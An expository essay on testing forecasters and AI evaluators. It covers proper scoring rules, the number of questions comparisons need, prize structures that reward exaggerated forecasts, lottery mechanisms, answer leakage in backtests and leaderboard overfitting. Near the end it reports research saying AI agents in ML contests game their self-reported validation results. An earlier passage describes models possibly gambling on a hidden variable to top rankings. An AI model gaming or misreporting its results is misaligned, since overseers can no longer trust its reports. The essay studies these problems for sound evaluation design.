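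Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that a simple comparison can identify which of two experts is informed. The tester multiplies the probabilities each expert gave to what happened and picks the expert with the larger product. This expert also has the higher total log score and, if both start with the same amount of money and bet by the Kelly rule, ends up with more. In the example, the forecaster who sees the coin typically has a product about 40 times larger after ten days.

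Strategy can't overcome this test, for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Let the informed expert report the true probability p and the other report q. The uninformed expert's product, relative to the informed one's, is multiplied by q/p if it rains and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. On average, that is

p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1

whatever q is. No choice of q lets the uninformed expert expect to gain ground, and the chance that they are ever 20 times ahead is at most 1 in 20. They can avoid falling behind only by giving nearly the same forecasts as the informed expert. As *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) summarises the result, either the test identifies the informed expert or the other's forecasts are close to the truth as well. An organiser should be content with either.

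*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a different test, called cross-calibration. If two experts forecast rain, the test groups the days on which, for example, one said 40 per cent and the other said 30. The frequency of rain on those days can't match both forecasts, so if such disagreements keep occurring, at least one expert fails. An expert who knows the true probabilities always passes in the long run. Whatever strategy a false expert uses, the set of true processes under which they could pass alongside a true expert is small in a topological sense, which doesn't imply a low probability.

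These results assume that at least one expert is informed. If none is, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test still picks a winner. Feinberg and Stewart offer some protection with a stricter version of their test, which two false experts almost never both pass, but it can fail a true expert whose probabilities lie on the boundary between two categories. This protection also depends on the false experts not coordinating their random choices, since they could otherwise act as one forecaster and pass together. Foster and Vohra report a later theorem by Olszewski and Sandroni showing that protection against false experts requires some risk of rejecting a true one. If a comparative test is meant to select any expert who knows the truth, several ignorant experts can pass it even without coordinating. A ranking therefore identifies the best evaluator in the group, but the organiser needs an outside reference,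 such as a market price or a panel of professionals, to learn whether that evaluator is any good.

A better score also doesn't prove that the winner's information is its own. Suppose an expert forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain on certain days, and it rains on only 40 per cent of them. A rival can wait for each 70 per cent forecast and replace it with the frequency of rain on earlier days with that forecast. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating" and prove that it lowers the Brier score in the long run by at least the expert's calibration score, which is 0.09 on those days. The rival wins using only the expert's forecasts and the record of past rain. Sealed submissions prevent this, at least until the organiser publishes the forecasts.

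### How many questions it takes

Real organisers have a limited number of questions, and luck affects every score. If two evaluators' average scores truly differ by d, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of s, the number of questions needed is about

((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between equal evaluators to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For a Brier difference of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the comparison needs 784 questions. Halving the difference to 0.005 quadruples the number to 3,136.

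A score difference of 0.01 separates an evaluator that always gives the exact probability from one that is always ten percentage points off. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) derives the standard deviation of the score difference on a single question as 2 × |b − p| × √(q(1 − q)), where b and p are the two forecasts and q is the event's true probability. For forecasts ten points apart on an even-chance event, this is exactly 0.1, so it takes nearly 800 such questions to tell the two evaluators apart. Rarer events are less noisy, and about 280 questions are enough if the true probability is 10 per cent.

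All this assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of ten about the same election or the same company, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 2,200. Many small markets on related events therefore provide less evidence than the same number of markets on unrelated events.

With many entrants, the top score is partly luck, even over hundreds of questions. Suppose 100 equally skilled evaluators each answer 784 questions, and each one's score on a question varies around the group's average by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An evaluator's average score then has a standard error of 0.0036, and the best of the 100 will typically be about 2.5 standard errors above the middle. The winner would appear 0.009 better than average with no extra skill, which is almost the difference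 the contest was large enough to detect. If skill and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores, about half of the winner's lead should disappear on new questions. Entrants who deliberately take risks to finish first make the problem worse (see the next section).

### AI forecasters on future events

Questions about the future are the cleanest test of AI forecasters, because nobody can have leaked the answers. In 2024, human experts were clearly ahead of the best language models. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite results from ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions and on which lower Brier scores are better. The best language models scored 0.136, or 0.122 when they could see a human crowd's forecast on market questions. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096.

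The gap between bots and professional forecasters had almost closed by the spring of 2026. Between January and April, the forecasting site Metaculus ran a tournament with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten bots that did best on the remaining questions and combined their forecasts into a team. This is a good design because luck that helped a bot get onto the team would not improve the team's score on the 99 questions used to compare it with the professionals.

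The bot team scored −1.25 against the professionals' team (95 per cent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). A score of zero would mean equal accuracy. In the previous comparison, over 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03 (interval −28.63 to −11.41). On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving that outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 to about 1 per cent less.

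The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. The result is consistent with a small lead for either side. Judging by the width of the interval, it would take roughly 1,700 questions to detect a true gap of 1.25 reliably. The professionals were more clearly ahead as individuals, with nine of the ten having a higher total score than every bot.

Metaculus also compared models directly by running 65 bots of its own with the same instructions. The best, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, averaged 11.32 points (interval 7.18 to 15.45), and the twelfth averaged 5.89 (interval 1.79 to 10.00). These intervals overlap even after almost 300 questions. None of Metaculus's bots finished in the top ten of the full tournament, where outside developers had added their own research tools and ways of combining several models' answers. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers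 after the previous tournament, in autumn 2025, and similarly found that among bots using leading models, the system built around the model mattered much more than the choice of model. This is some evidence for open entry, since outsiders found improvements that the organiser's standard bots lacked.

Companies now sell this kind of forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes Preseen, whose founder reported that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. The founder of another company, FutureSearch, reported beating the stock market by 25 per cent. People and bots both competed in the spring Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions. Humans took the first two places and a Preseen bot came third. According to the article, the best humans and the best bots are too close to tell apart.

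With a standard deviation of 0.1 per question, a fifty-question tournament can reliably detect only Brier differences of about 0.04 or more, and 0.04 was the whole gap between superforecasters and unaided language models in 2024. The next Cup's interim results illustrate how much luck affects the rankings. Partway through the summer, two humans and two bots from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th.

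### Profits and stakes

Preseen's profit is hard to attribute to luck. By the same algebra as for the two experts, someone who bets at fair prices has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever multiplying their money by 57,000. Luck would explain the profit well only if tens of thousands of others had tried something similar and failed unreported. But the profit doesn't show that the bot forecasts better than a professional who studies the same question. Astral Codex Ten points out that a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for mistaken prices, while a person might spend hours finding one and then be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. The founder did not expect to repeat the profit, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money.

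Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that profit is a poor measure of forecasting ability because it also depends on timing, the size of bets and appetite for risk. They cite Prediction Arena, an experiment in which six leading models traded real money for 57 days. On Kalshi every model lost between 16 and 30.8 per cent, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1 per cent. Forecasting ability can hardly explain such a difference.

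Unequal bets cause much of the noise in a trader's profit. If a trader makes 100 bets and puts half the money on one of them, the total profit is about as informative as four equal bets would be. A Brier score counts all 100 questions equally. When stakes are equal, though, profit is less noisy than the Brier score. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and the trader correctly believes that the event has a 65 per cent chance. Ignoring fees, it takes about 710 such bets to establish that the trader makes money and about 2,850 questions to establish that their Brier score beats the price's. But profit from equal bets shows only whether the true chance is above or below the price. A trader who believed the chance was 99 per cent would buy the same contract and earn the same profit, but would have a worse Brier score over many such bets.

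*Foresight Arena* is a contest designed to avoid these problems. AI agents forecast questions from Polymarket without trading on them, and each agent commits to its answers before it can see anyone else's. An agent's score is the Brier score of the market price minus its own, so an agent that copies the price gets zero. Even so, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 1,400, for agents that typically differ from the market by 15 percentage points. In their simulation of 350 forecasts per agent, the best agent had an advantage of 0.0049 with a standard error of 0.0036, which is too small to distinguish from luck.

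Unequal stakes make profit noisy, but they can show how confident an evaluator is. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three language models predicted whether six others would correctly answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions. In one version the predictors only said yes or no. In the other they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of an invented currency at even odds. They started with a million units and were told to finish with as many as possible. After every 25 questions, the predictors learned which predictions had been right. Each version had nine runs and 5,400 predictions.

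With stakes, 81.5 per cent of predictions were correct, against 79.1 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.089). The size of the stake was much more informative:

| Stake | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The stakes ranked the predictions well, but they were not calibrated probabilities. Risking almost nothing at even odds suggests that a bettor thinks the chances are close to even, yet the smallest bets won about three quarters of the time. The predictors with stakes also improved faster, by 12.0 percentage points from the first round to the last, compared with 2.9 for those without. Much of this improvement may have come from learning which models were weak. Four of the six models answered at least 90 per cent of the questions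 correctly and the other two fewer than 40 per cent, so a predictor that always said yes for the strong four and no for the weak two would have been right 86 per cent of the time. The predictors with stakes reached 87 per cent only in the final round. The predictors without stakes could say only yes or no, so the experiment does not show whether asking them for a probability would have revealed their confidence just as well.

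## Why prizes for first place reward exaggerated forecasts

The second condition is that honest reports pay best. A proper scoring rule ensures this when the organiser pays each evaluator its score, but most contests use scores only to rank the entrants and pay those at the top. A single large prize attracts more publicity than many small payments and costs less to administer. But it also rewards entrants for maximising their chance of finishing first instead of their expected score, and they can often improve that chance by exaggerating their forecasts.

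### The smallest case

Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 0.7 chance, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report 0.7, they tie and each has an even chance of the prize. If one reports 0.71 instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 70 per cent of the time, and their expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001. The other can respond with 0.72, and both keep raising their reports until they reach 1. Neither then gains by moving back down, since the lower report would win only 30 per cent of the time. The organiser therefore learns only that both forecasters think the event more likely than not, even though the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

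With three entrants, the most accurate may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice can win only by reporting 0 or 1, which gives her an even chance.

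Even a small prize for first place gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate when most of their pay depends on their score. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) model forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival, and find that they should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. In the example with two forecasters, one who believes 0.7 benefits from reporting 0.71 if winning is worth more to them than 0.0005 points of Brier score.

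A better ranking formula would not help either. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) proves that a contest that picks its winner without randomness cannot always make honesty strictly the best policy. A forecast can affect the result of such a contest in only finitely many ways, but a forecaster could hold any of infinitely many beliefs, so some dishonest reports must do as well as honest ones.

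### Many questions and many entrants

Entrants exploit this in practice. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest for predicting US college basketball games, run on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle. Landgraf modelled the games, then modelled what the other competitors would probably submit, and looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". Witkowski and colleagues point out that entrants who do this spend effort predicting their rivals that they could have spent predicting the games.

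Contestants who can see the standings can also adjust their forecasts to their position. Near the end, players who are behind have a reason to gamble, while the leader has a reason to play safe. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a university contest on the 2010 football World Cup. MacKay was leading with a few games to go and switched to more cautious forecasts, which turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers' probabilities that the runner-up had submitted throughout. Collecting every forecast before the first match prevents these late changes, but it wouldn't have stopped Landgraf.

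How much a contestant gains by exaggerating depends on the number of questions. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a tournament with five questions and prizes for the top three. One contestant knew the true probabilities and competed against 30 others of varying skill. This contestant finished in the top three 13.5 per cent of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2 per cent when distorting one answer, and 17.3 per cent when distorting two. The benefit of distorting one answer shrank considerably once there were about ten questions.

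Exaggeration still beat honesty in another of their simulations, which had ten yes-or-no questions. Some skilled forecasters took the question they thought closest to even and answered it with 0 or 100 per cent, chosen at random. They reached the top five more often than any other group. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached it least often, behind even the unskilled ones, whose large errors sometimes happened to be in the right direction.

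Large errors can help a forecaster win even when nobody makes them on purpose. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions. The most accurate contestant always gave the true probability, the least accurate missed it by about 30 percentage points, and the others were spread evenly in between. Each error was randomly too high or too low. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best contestants never won.

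This is surprising because the more accurate contestant usually wins when there are only two. In the same model, someone who is typically off by 10 points beats someone who is typically off by 15 in 78 per cent of tournaments. But the best contestants all give nearly the same forecasts, so their scores are nearly the same, as if they were a single entrant. The other contestants' scores spread out around theirs, and a few end up higher by luck.

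Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.5. A perfect forecaster's Brier scores on 100 questions add up to exactly 25. Someone who reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random averages a total of 26, which is worse, but has about a 15 per cent chance of beating 25. With thirty such contestants, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is about 99 per cent.

The paradox weakens when no contestant is close to perfect. When Aldous made even the best contestants miss by 15 points, more accurate contestants were more likely to win, though the best still won less often than one might expect. The model also assumes contestants' errors are independent. People who rely on the same evidence tend to err in the same direction, so real contestants would probably spread out less evenly around the truth.

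### Betting on one hidden variable

Adding questions helps much less if one unknown fact affects many of the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that has to forecast political and economic events of 2025 in September 2024, such as whether the US government would resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election that November. An honest model estimates each event's probability under either winner and averages the two, weighted by each candidate's chances. A model has a better chance of ranking first if it assumes that one candidate will win and answers every question accordingly. If that candidate does win, it outscores the honest model on many of the questions.

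They illustrate this with a hidden coin toss. Each event in the contest has a two-thirds chance of happening if the coin lands heads and a one-third chance if it lands tails. One forecaster always reports 2/3, another always reports 1/3, and an honest one always reports 1/2. The table gives their expected log scores per question, where higher is better.

| Report | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
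|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but usually comes second, whichever way the coin lands. The honest forecaster wins about 14 per cent of contests with ten questions but only about 4 per cent of those with 100, because luck is less likely in a longer contest to put the honest forecaster ahead of the gambler who guessed the coin correctly.

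Paleka and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether current language models bet in this way. The strategy requires a model to make the same assumption in all its answers, and they note that the models' forecasts were not very consistent with one another. But a benchmark can select for such bets even if no model is following a strategy. If an organiser tests many models with different biases, one whose bias happens to match the election result is likely to come top, and its score will overstate its ability.

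As a remedy, they suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods. The date when the models make their forecasts also has to change, so that the 2024 election is a hidden variable in only one test. They also suggest borrowing from finance, where investors judge a fund by its average return and by how much its returns vary.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

A contest without randomness cannot make honesty strictly the best strategy, so Witkowski and colleagues award the prize by lottery. Their method, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), has three steps for a single question with n evaluators.

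1. Once the result is in, the organiser gives each evaluator a score of 1 minus its Brier score, so that higher is better and every score lies between 0 and 1.
2. Each evaluator's chance of winning is 1/n + (1/n) × (its own score − the average score of the others).
3. The organiser draws the winner using these chances, which always add up to 1.

In the example with two forecasters who both believe the probability is 0.7, suppose one reports 0.7 and the other exaggerates to 1. The exaggerator's chance of winning is 54.5 per cent if the event happens and 24.5 per cent if it doesn't, or 45.5 per cent overall. The exaggerator would have had a 50 per cent chance by reporting 0.7, so exaggeration now lowers the chance of winning.

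An evaluator cannot change the others' scores, so under a proper rule an honest report gives it the best chance of winning. The idea of subtracting the others' average score comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which used it for payments. Dividing each score by the total of all the scores would lead evaluators to bias their reports, because the total depends on the result and the same improvement in score would therefore be worth more under some results than others.

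When there are several questions, the organiser runs a lottery for each. Each lottery awards one point, and the evaluator with the most points wins the prize. Witkowski and colleagues call this version I-ELF, although other researchers call it ELF. Honest reporting is strictly best for evaluators who believe the questions are independent, whatever the others report. If the questions are in fact independent, the chance that the most accurate evaluator wins approaches 100 per cent as the number of questions grows.

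I-ELF fails in the case of the hidden coin toss, because the gambler who guessed correctly can expect more points per question than the honest forecaster. The organiser could instead pick one question at random and give the whole prize to the winner of that question's lottery. Honesty is then the best strategy however the questions are related, but accuracy adds little to an entrant's chance of winning. With 100 entrants, even a perfect evaluator has at most a 2 per cent chance.

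I-ELF also needs a great many questions. With n entrants, a perfect evaluator wins each point with a probability of at most 2/n, so a bad but lucky rival can easily collect more points in a short contest. Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number of questions needed grows slightly faster than the number of entrants. They propose a cheaper method, called multiplicative weights, in which an evaluator's chance of winning is proportional to

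e^(η × total score)

where η is a small number that the organiser chooses. The weights of Kelly bettors also grow by multiplication, but here a small η keeps the growth gentle. No single question then changes anyone's chance by much, and the chance rises almost in proportion to the score on that question. This makes honesty approximately best. At the setting used for the table below, evaluators have no reason to move any report more than one percentage point from their true belief.

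The table applies their formulas to a contest that should have a 95 per cent chance of picking a winner whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best entrant's.

| How the organiser picks the winner | Questions for 100 entrants | Questions for 10,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if everyone were honest | 1,520 | 2,440 |
| Most lottery points (I-ELF) | 444,000 | 68 million |
| Multiplicative weights | 166,000 | 258,000 |

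These numbers of questions are sufficient in the worst case, and a real contest might need far fewer. But 0.1 is a very loose target, more than twice the gap between superforecasters and unaided language models in 2024. Tightening it to 0.04 multiplies every number by about six. An organiser with a few hundred questions gets no useful guarantee from any of these methods. The lotteries still make honest forecasting the best strategy, or nearly the best, when questions are unrelated.

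The organiser needs even more questions when the questions are related. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) proves that multiplicative weights still works if each question depends strongly on only a few others, but the number of questions needed grows with the square of the size of these related groups. For groups of ten, the paper's formula gives about 39 million questions for 100 entrants. If one hidden variable affects every question, as in the coin example, the contest in effect has only one question, and adding more does not help the organiser find a good forecaster.

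### Paying in proportion to score

An organiser who can divide the prize doesn't need a lottery. The organiser can pay each evaluator a share of the prize equal to its chance of winning under ELF. The total payment always equals the budget, and each evaluator gets the highest expected payment by reporting honestly.

However, such payments hardly reward skill. With a budget of $10,000 and 100 entrants, the average payment is $100 and nobody can earn more than $200. An evaluator whose Brier score is 0.04 better than the others' average earns $104. Few developers would do much work for the extra $4, and an evaluator that copied a public forecast might earn nearly as much. Sempere and Lawsen describe the dilemma for lotteries in which the organiser chooses how many tickets each score earns. If the rewards vary too little with the score, entrants have little reason to work, and if they rise too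 steeply for the best scores, entrants again gain by exaggerating. A bonus for passing a threshold also rewards exaggeration, which is why MacKay recommends that a forecaster's bonus be proportional to the score.

Reputation can undo any of these repairs. Employers use Kaggle rankings to recruit, and an AI company can advertise a first place. An entrant that values a high rank more than the payment will exaggerate even when the payment rule is proper, and it can publicise only the contests in which exaggerating worked. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, though the organiser might then have to offer more money.

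The score also has to stay proper after the organiser adjusts it for practical reasons. In 2021 the forecasting site Good Judgment Open averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". The forecast for the first two weeks determines the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if the event doesn't. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that someone who believes 10 per cent should report 74 per cent for those two weeks. Dividing the sum of the daily scores by the question's planned length, even if it resolves early, would fix this.

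### When the organiser combines the entries

Many organisers want a good combined forecast and don't mind who wins. For them, exaggeration may do less harm and can even help. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) models contestants who each estimate a quantity from one piece of shared evidence and one piece of private evidence. A prize for the closest estimate leads them to exaggerate their private evidence, and this makes the average of their estimates more accurate than if they had been honest.

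An average of honest estimates relies too heavily on the shared evidence. Suppose the shared evidence points to 100, the truth is 120, and the contestants' private evidence averages 120. Many honest contestants who give the two equal weight will produce an average estimate of 110. If they exaggerate by putting three quarters of the weight on their private evidence, the average is 115, which is closer to the truth.

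Exaggerated forecasts can also average out to the probability that entrants actually believe. Suppose ten entrants all believe that an event has a 0.7 chance, and the prize goes to the best score on that one question, with ties shared. If seven report 1 and three report 0, each has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and nobody can gain by switching. Every entry is badly exaggerated, but the average is exactly 0.7. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, quoted by Paleka and colleagues, used similar reasoning and divided the probability that a set of predictions was accurate by the number of competitors who had made similar ones. The same balance would hold for bets on an election if the share of entrants betting on each candidate matched that candidate's chances.

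This balance is fragile. Entrants who cannot see one another's choices have to guess, and if each of the ten independently reports 1 with probability 0.7, their average will typically miss by about 14 percentage points. Evaluators built on the same model might all take the same side.

Witkowski and colleagues also point out that other ways of combining forecasts, some of which push the average towards 0 or 1, consistently outperform plain averages and can take advantage of honest reports. An organiser who receives honest forecasts can therefore make the combined forecast more extreme itself when that helps. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision maker can correct for exaggeration by others, but this requires knowing how much each forecaster exaggerates, and a report of 1 could come from a belief of 0.7 or 0.95. Combining entries also doesn't help an organiser who runs the contest to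 choose one model for later use. In the contest with ten entrants, the winning entry is always a forecast of 0 or 1.

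## Leaked answers and leaderboard probing in model competitions

The third condition is that scores measure performance on unseen questions. Evaluators may still find hidden answers in the data, on the web or in the scores that the organiser publishes. Organisers of machine-learning contests have the longest experience with these problems, mostly on Kaggle, which opened in 2010.

A Kaggle contestant receives training data with the answers and a test set without them, and submits predictions for the whole test set as often as the rules allow. Kaggle scores each submission on one part of the test set and shows the result on a public leaderboard. Scores on the rest, the private holdout, decide the final ranking, and Kaggle reveals them only after the deadline. Contestants are not supposed to know which questions belong to which part.

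Three faults can make a high score misleading. Leakage gives evaluators information about the answers that they would lack in real use. Fitting to the public leaderboard means trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best on the public questions, a result that depends partly on luck. Extraction means submitting predictions designed to reveal the hidden answers through the scores. A private holdout protects the final ranking against fitting and extraction, but leakage usually affects the private answers as much as the public ones.

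### Leakage

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Whether information is legitimate depends on what the model is for. A model that predicts next week's share price may use last week's price but not next month's, even if next month's is in the data.

In the 2011 Social Network Challenge on Kaggle, contestants received a network of anonymous users and had to predict which further links between them were real. Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein won by working out who many of the users were. The network came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they could look up many of the links in their own copy of Flickr's data. Their method took considerable skill, but it would not help anyone predict friendships that have yet to form.

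In Kaggle's practice contest on the Titanic, contestants predict which passengers survived, but the passenger lists are public. The blogger krbnite, in *The Many Faces of Data Leakage*, attributes the perfect scores at the top of the leaderboard to people who looked up the survivors. Organisers can also leak answers by accident, for example by leaving the test file sorted by answer. A model that uses only the row number can then get a perfect score on both the public and private questions.

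### Testing AI forecasters on past events

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often test AI forecasters on past events. In these backtests, they give the model only information from before some date and ask about events after it. Paleka and colleagues found several ways that answers can leak to the model.

The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. If a test written in 2025 uses only questions that have already resolved, and one from 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, the answer must be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published set, and at least 10 per cent in another, allowed this kind of deduction.

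Writing the questions afterwards from news reports creates a different bias, because newspapers seldom report what didn't happen. Some questions are so specific that nobody would have asked them beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. On one set of news-based questions, even weak classifiers that exploited such clues were right more than 80 per cent of the time.

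Search engines also leak answers. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January to September 2024, one result dated 14 January mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which it won in October. Ranking can reveal later events even when every page is correctly dated. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began.

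It is harder to check what a model learned in training. Developers publish a training cutoff date as guidance for users, but do not guarantee that the training data ends there. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 first answered that there was no known meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. After Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date and place of their November meeting. The second answer may have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a possible visit.

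Small leaks can have large effects on the score. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest probability to the correct answer, the error that remains is 1 − w times the original. The Brier score squares the error, so a score of b improves by

b × w × (2 − w)

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) tested this formula by planting leaked answers in one of two matched models and comparing their forecasts on 1,646 resolved questions from ForecastBench. Larger leaks produced larger improvements, and most of the benefit came on hard questions, as the formula predicts. By the same formula, a leak that moved every forecast 16 per cent of the way to the answer would have lowered the language models' 2024 score from 0.136 to the superforecasters' 0.096.

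How much leakage matters depends on the task. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) compares three. Ranking stocks from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic is highly sensitive to leakage, because the right answer depends on events no one could have foreseen. Predicting basketball players' salaries is less sensitive. Predicting US Supreme Court decisions is the least sensitive, because the decisions depend mainly on older law and on opinions the judges have already published.

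Leaks can also be rare. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict Polymarket prices from summaries of search results. Eight of 1,024 summaries (under 1 per cent) contained the price or a figure close to it. A rival model received the same summaries, so the leak did not favour either model.

Paleka and colleagues suggest using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, treating a model's release date as its cutoff, and searching only sources with reliable dates. These remedies leave fewer questions and a weaker search tool. Filtering out pages that contain later information can also make a forecaster look better than it is, because the earlier version of such a page may have pointed to the wrong answer and misled the forecaster.

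### Fitting to the public leaderboard

A contestant can overfit a public leaderboard without any forbidden information. A contestant might submit 100 versions of a model, each of which answers 80 per cent of all questions correctly, to a leaderboard based on 400 questions. Each version's public score would have a standard error of two percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of them would score about 85 per cent on the leaderboard but only about 80 per cent on the private holdout. With 40,000 public questions, the best public score would be only about 80.5 per cent.

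One example is the M5 Forecasting contest, in which contestants predicted Walmart's sales. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) reports that many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because this suited the period scored on the public leaderboard. They expected sales to rise in June 2016 as in earlier years, but sales did not follow that pattern, and the inflated forecasts ranked poorly. This was partly because the public and private leaderboards covered different months, so even a model that fitted the public period for sound reasons could have failed.

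In 2014, researchers believed that such failures were common, and *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* described Kaggle contests as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. Overfitting means learning the peculiarities of particular questions instead of something that carries over to new ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) checked this by comparing every submission's public score with its private one in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If contestants had been fitting to the leaderboard, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled.

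In most of the contests, public and private scores rose together. Among the 34 contests scored by the percentage of correct answers, the average gap between the two scores was usually within two percentage points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Five contests had larger gaps. One had not divided its questions randomly, and the other four had very little data in at least one of the two sets, such as a public set of 90 examples or recordings from only seven people. In the four most popular of the 34 contests, the gap was about one percentage point at most among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting to the public score should be worst.

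The earlier belief may have come partly from looking at ranks instead of scores. When hundreds of contestants have nearly equal scores, small random differences between the public and private questions can move someone down a hundred places even if nobody has overfitted. An organiser who just wants a good model can mostly ignore these changes in rank, but they matter a great deal when only the winner is paid.

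The contests that Roelofs and colleagues studied had several protections. Many had very large test sets. The most popular, on predicting voting outcomes, received 35,247 submissions, but its public and private test sets each had almost 250,000 questions. Contestants saw only an overall score and knew that the private set would decide the prizes, so they had little to gain from inflating their public scores. Different versions of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a contestant choosing among them has less random variation to exploit than in the example with 100 independent versions.

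Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples. A jury that compares projects carefully may produce only a few hundred answers, so an organiser who relies on one can take little reassurance from the researchers' result.

### AI agents as contestants

The 2019 study examined work by people, but AI agents can now write the code, run the experiments and choose the submission, and they can try many more versions. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* describes a March 2026 contest in which three language models ran 850 experiments and helped a contestant finish first. Extensive searching can therefore produce a model that wins on hidden data.

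Agents often choose the wrong version of their work to submit. Researchers commonly test them on MLE-bench, which turns 75 old Kaggle contests into an offline test and compares each agent's score with the human leaderboard (*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, 2026). An agent usually sets aside part of its training data as a validation set to score its own attempts. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of contests where agents won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported results and to repeated use of the same validation set. Coding errors can also inflate validation scores.

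The contest organiser DrivenData saw the same problem when it ran two agents on its own past contests. Each agent had 24 hours and no expert guidance. Clark's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* compares the submission each agent chose with the best one it produced.

| Contest | Agent | Rank of chosen submission | Rank of best submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in wildlife photographs (573 entrants) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51 | 20 |
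| | GPT-5.2 Codex | 20 | 11 |
| Who had been vaccinated against flu (2,277 entrants) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 251 | 251 |
| | GPT-5.2 Codex | 297 | 297 |
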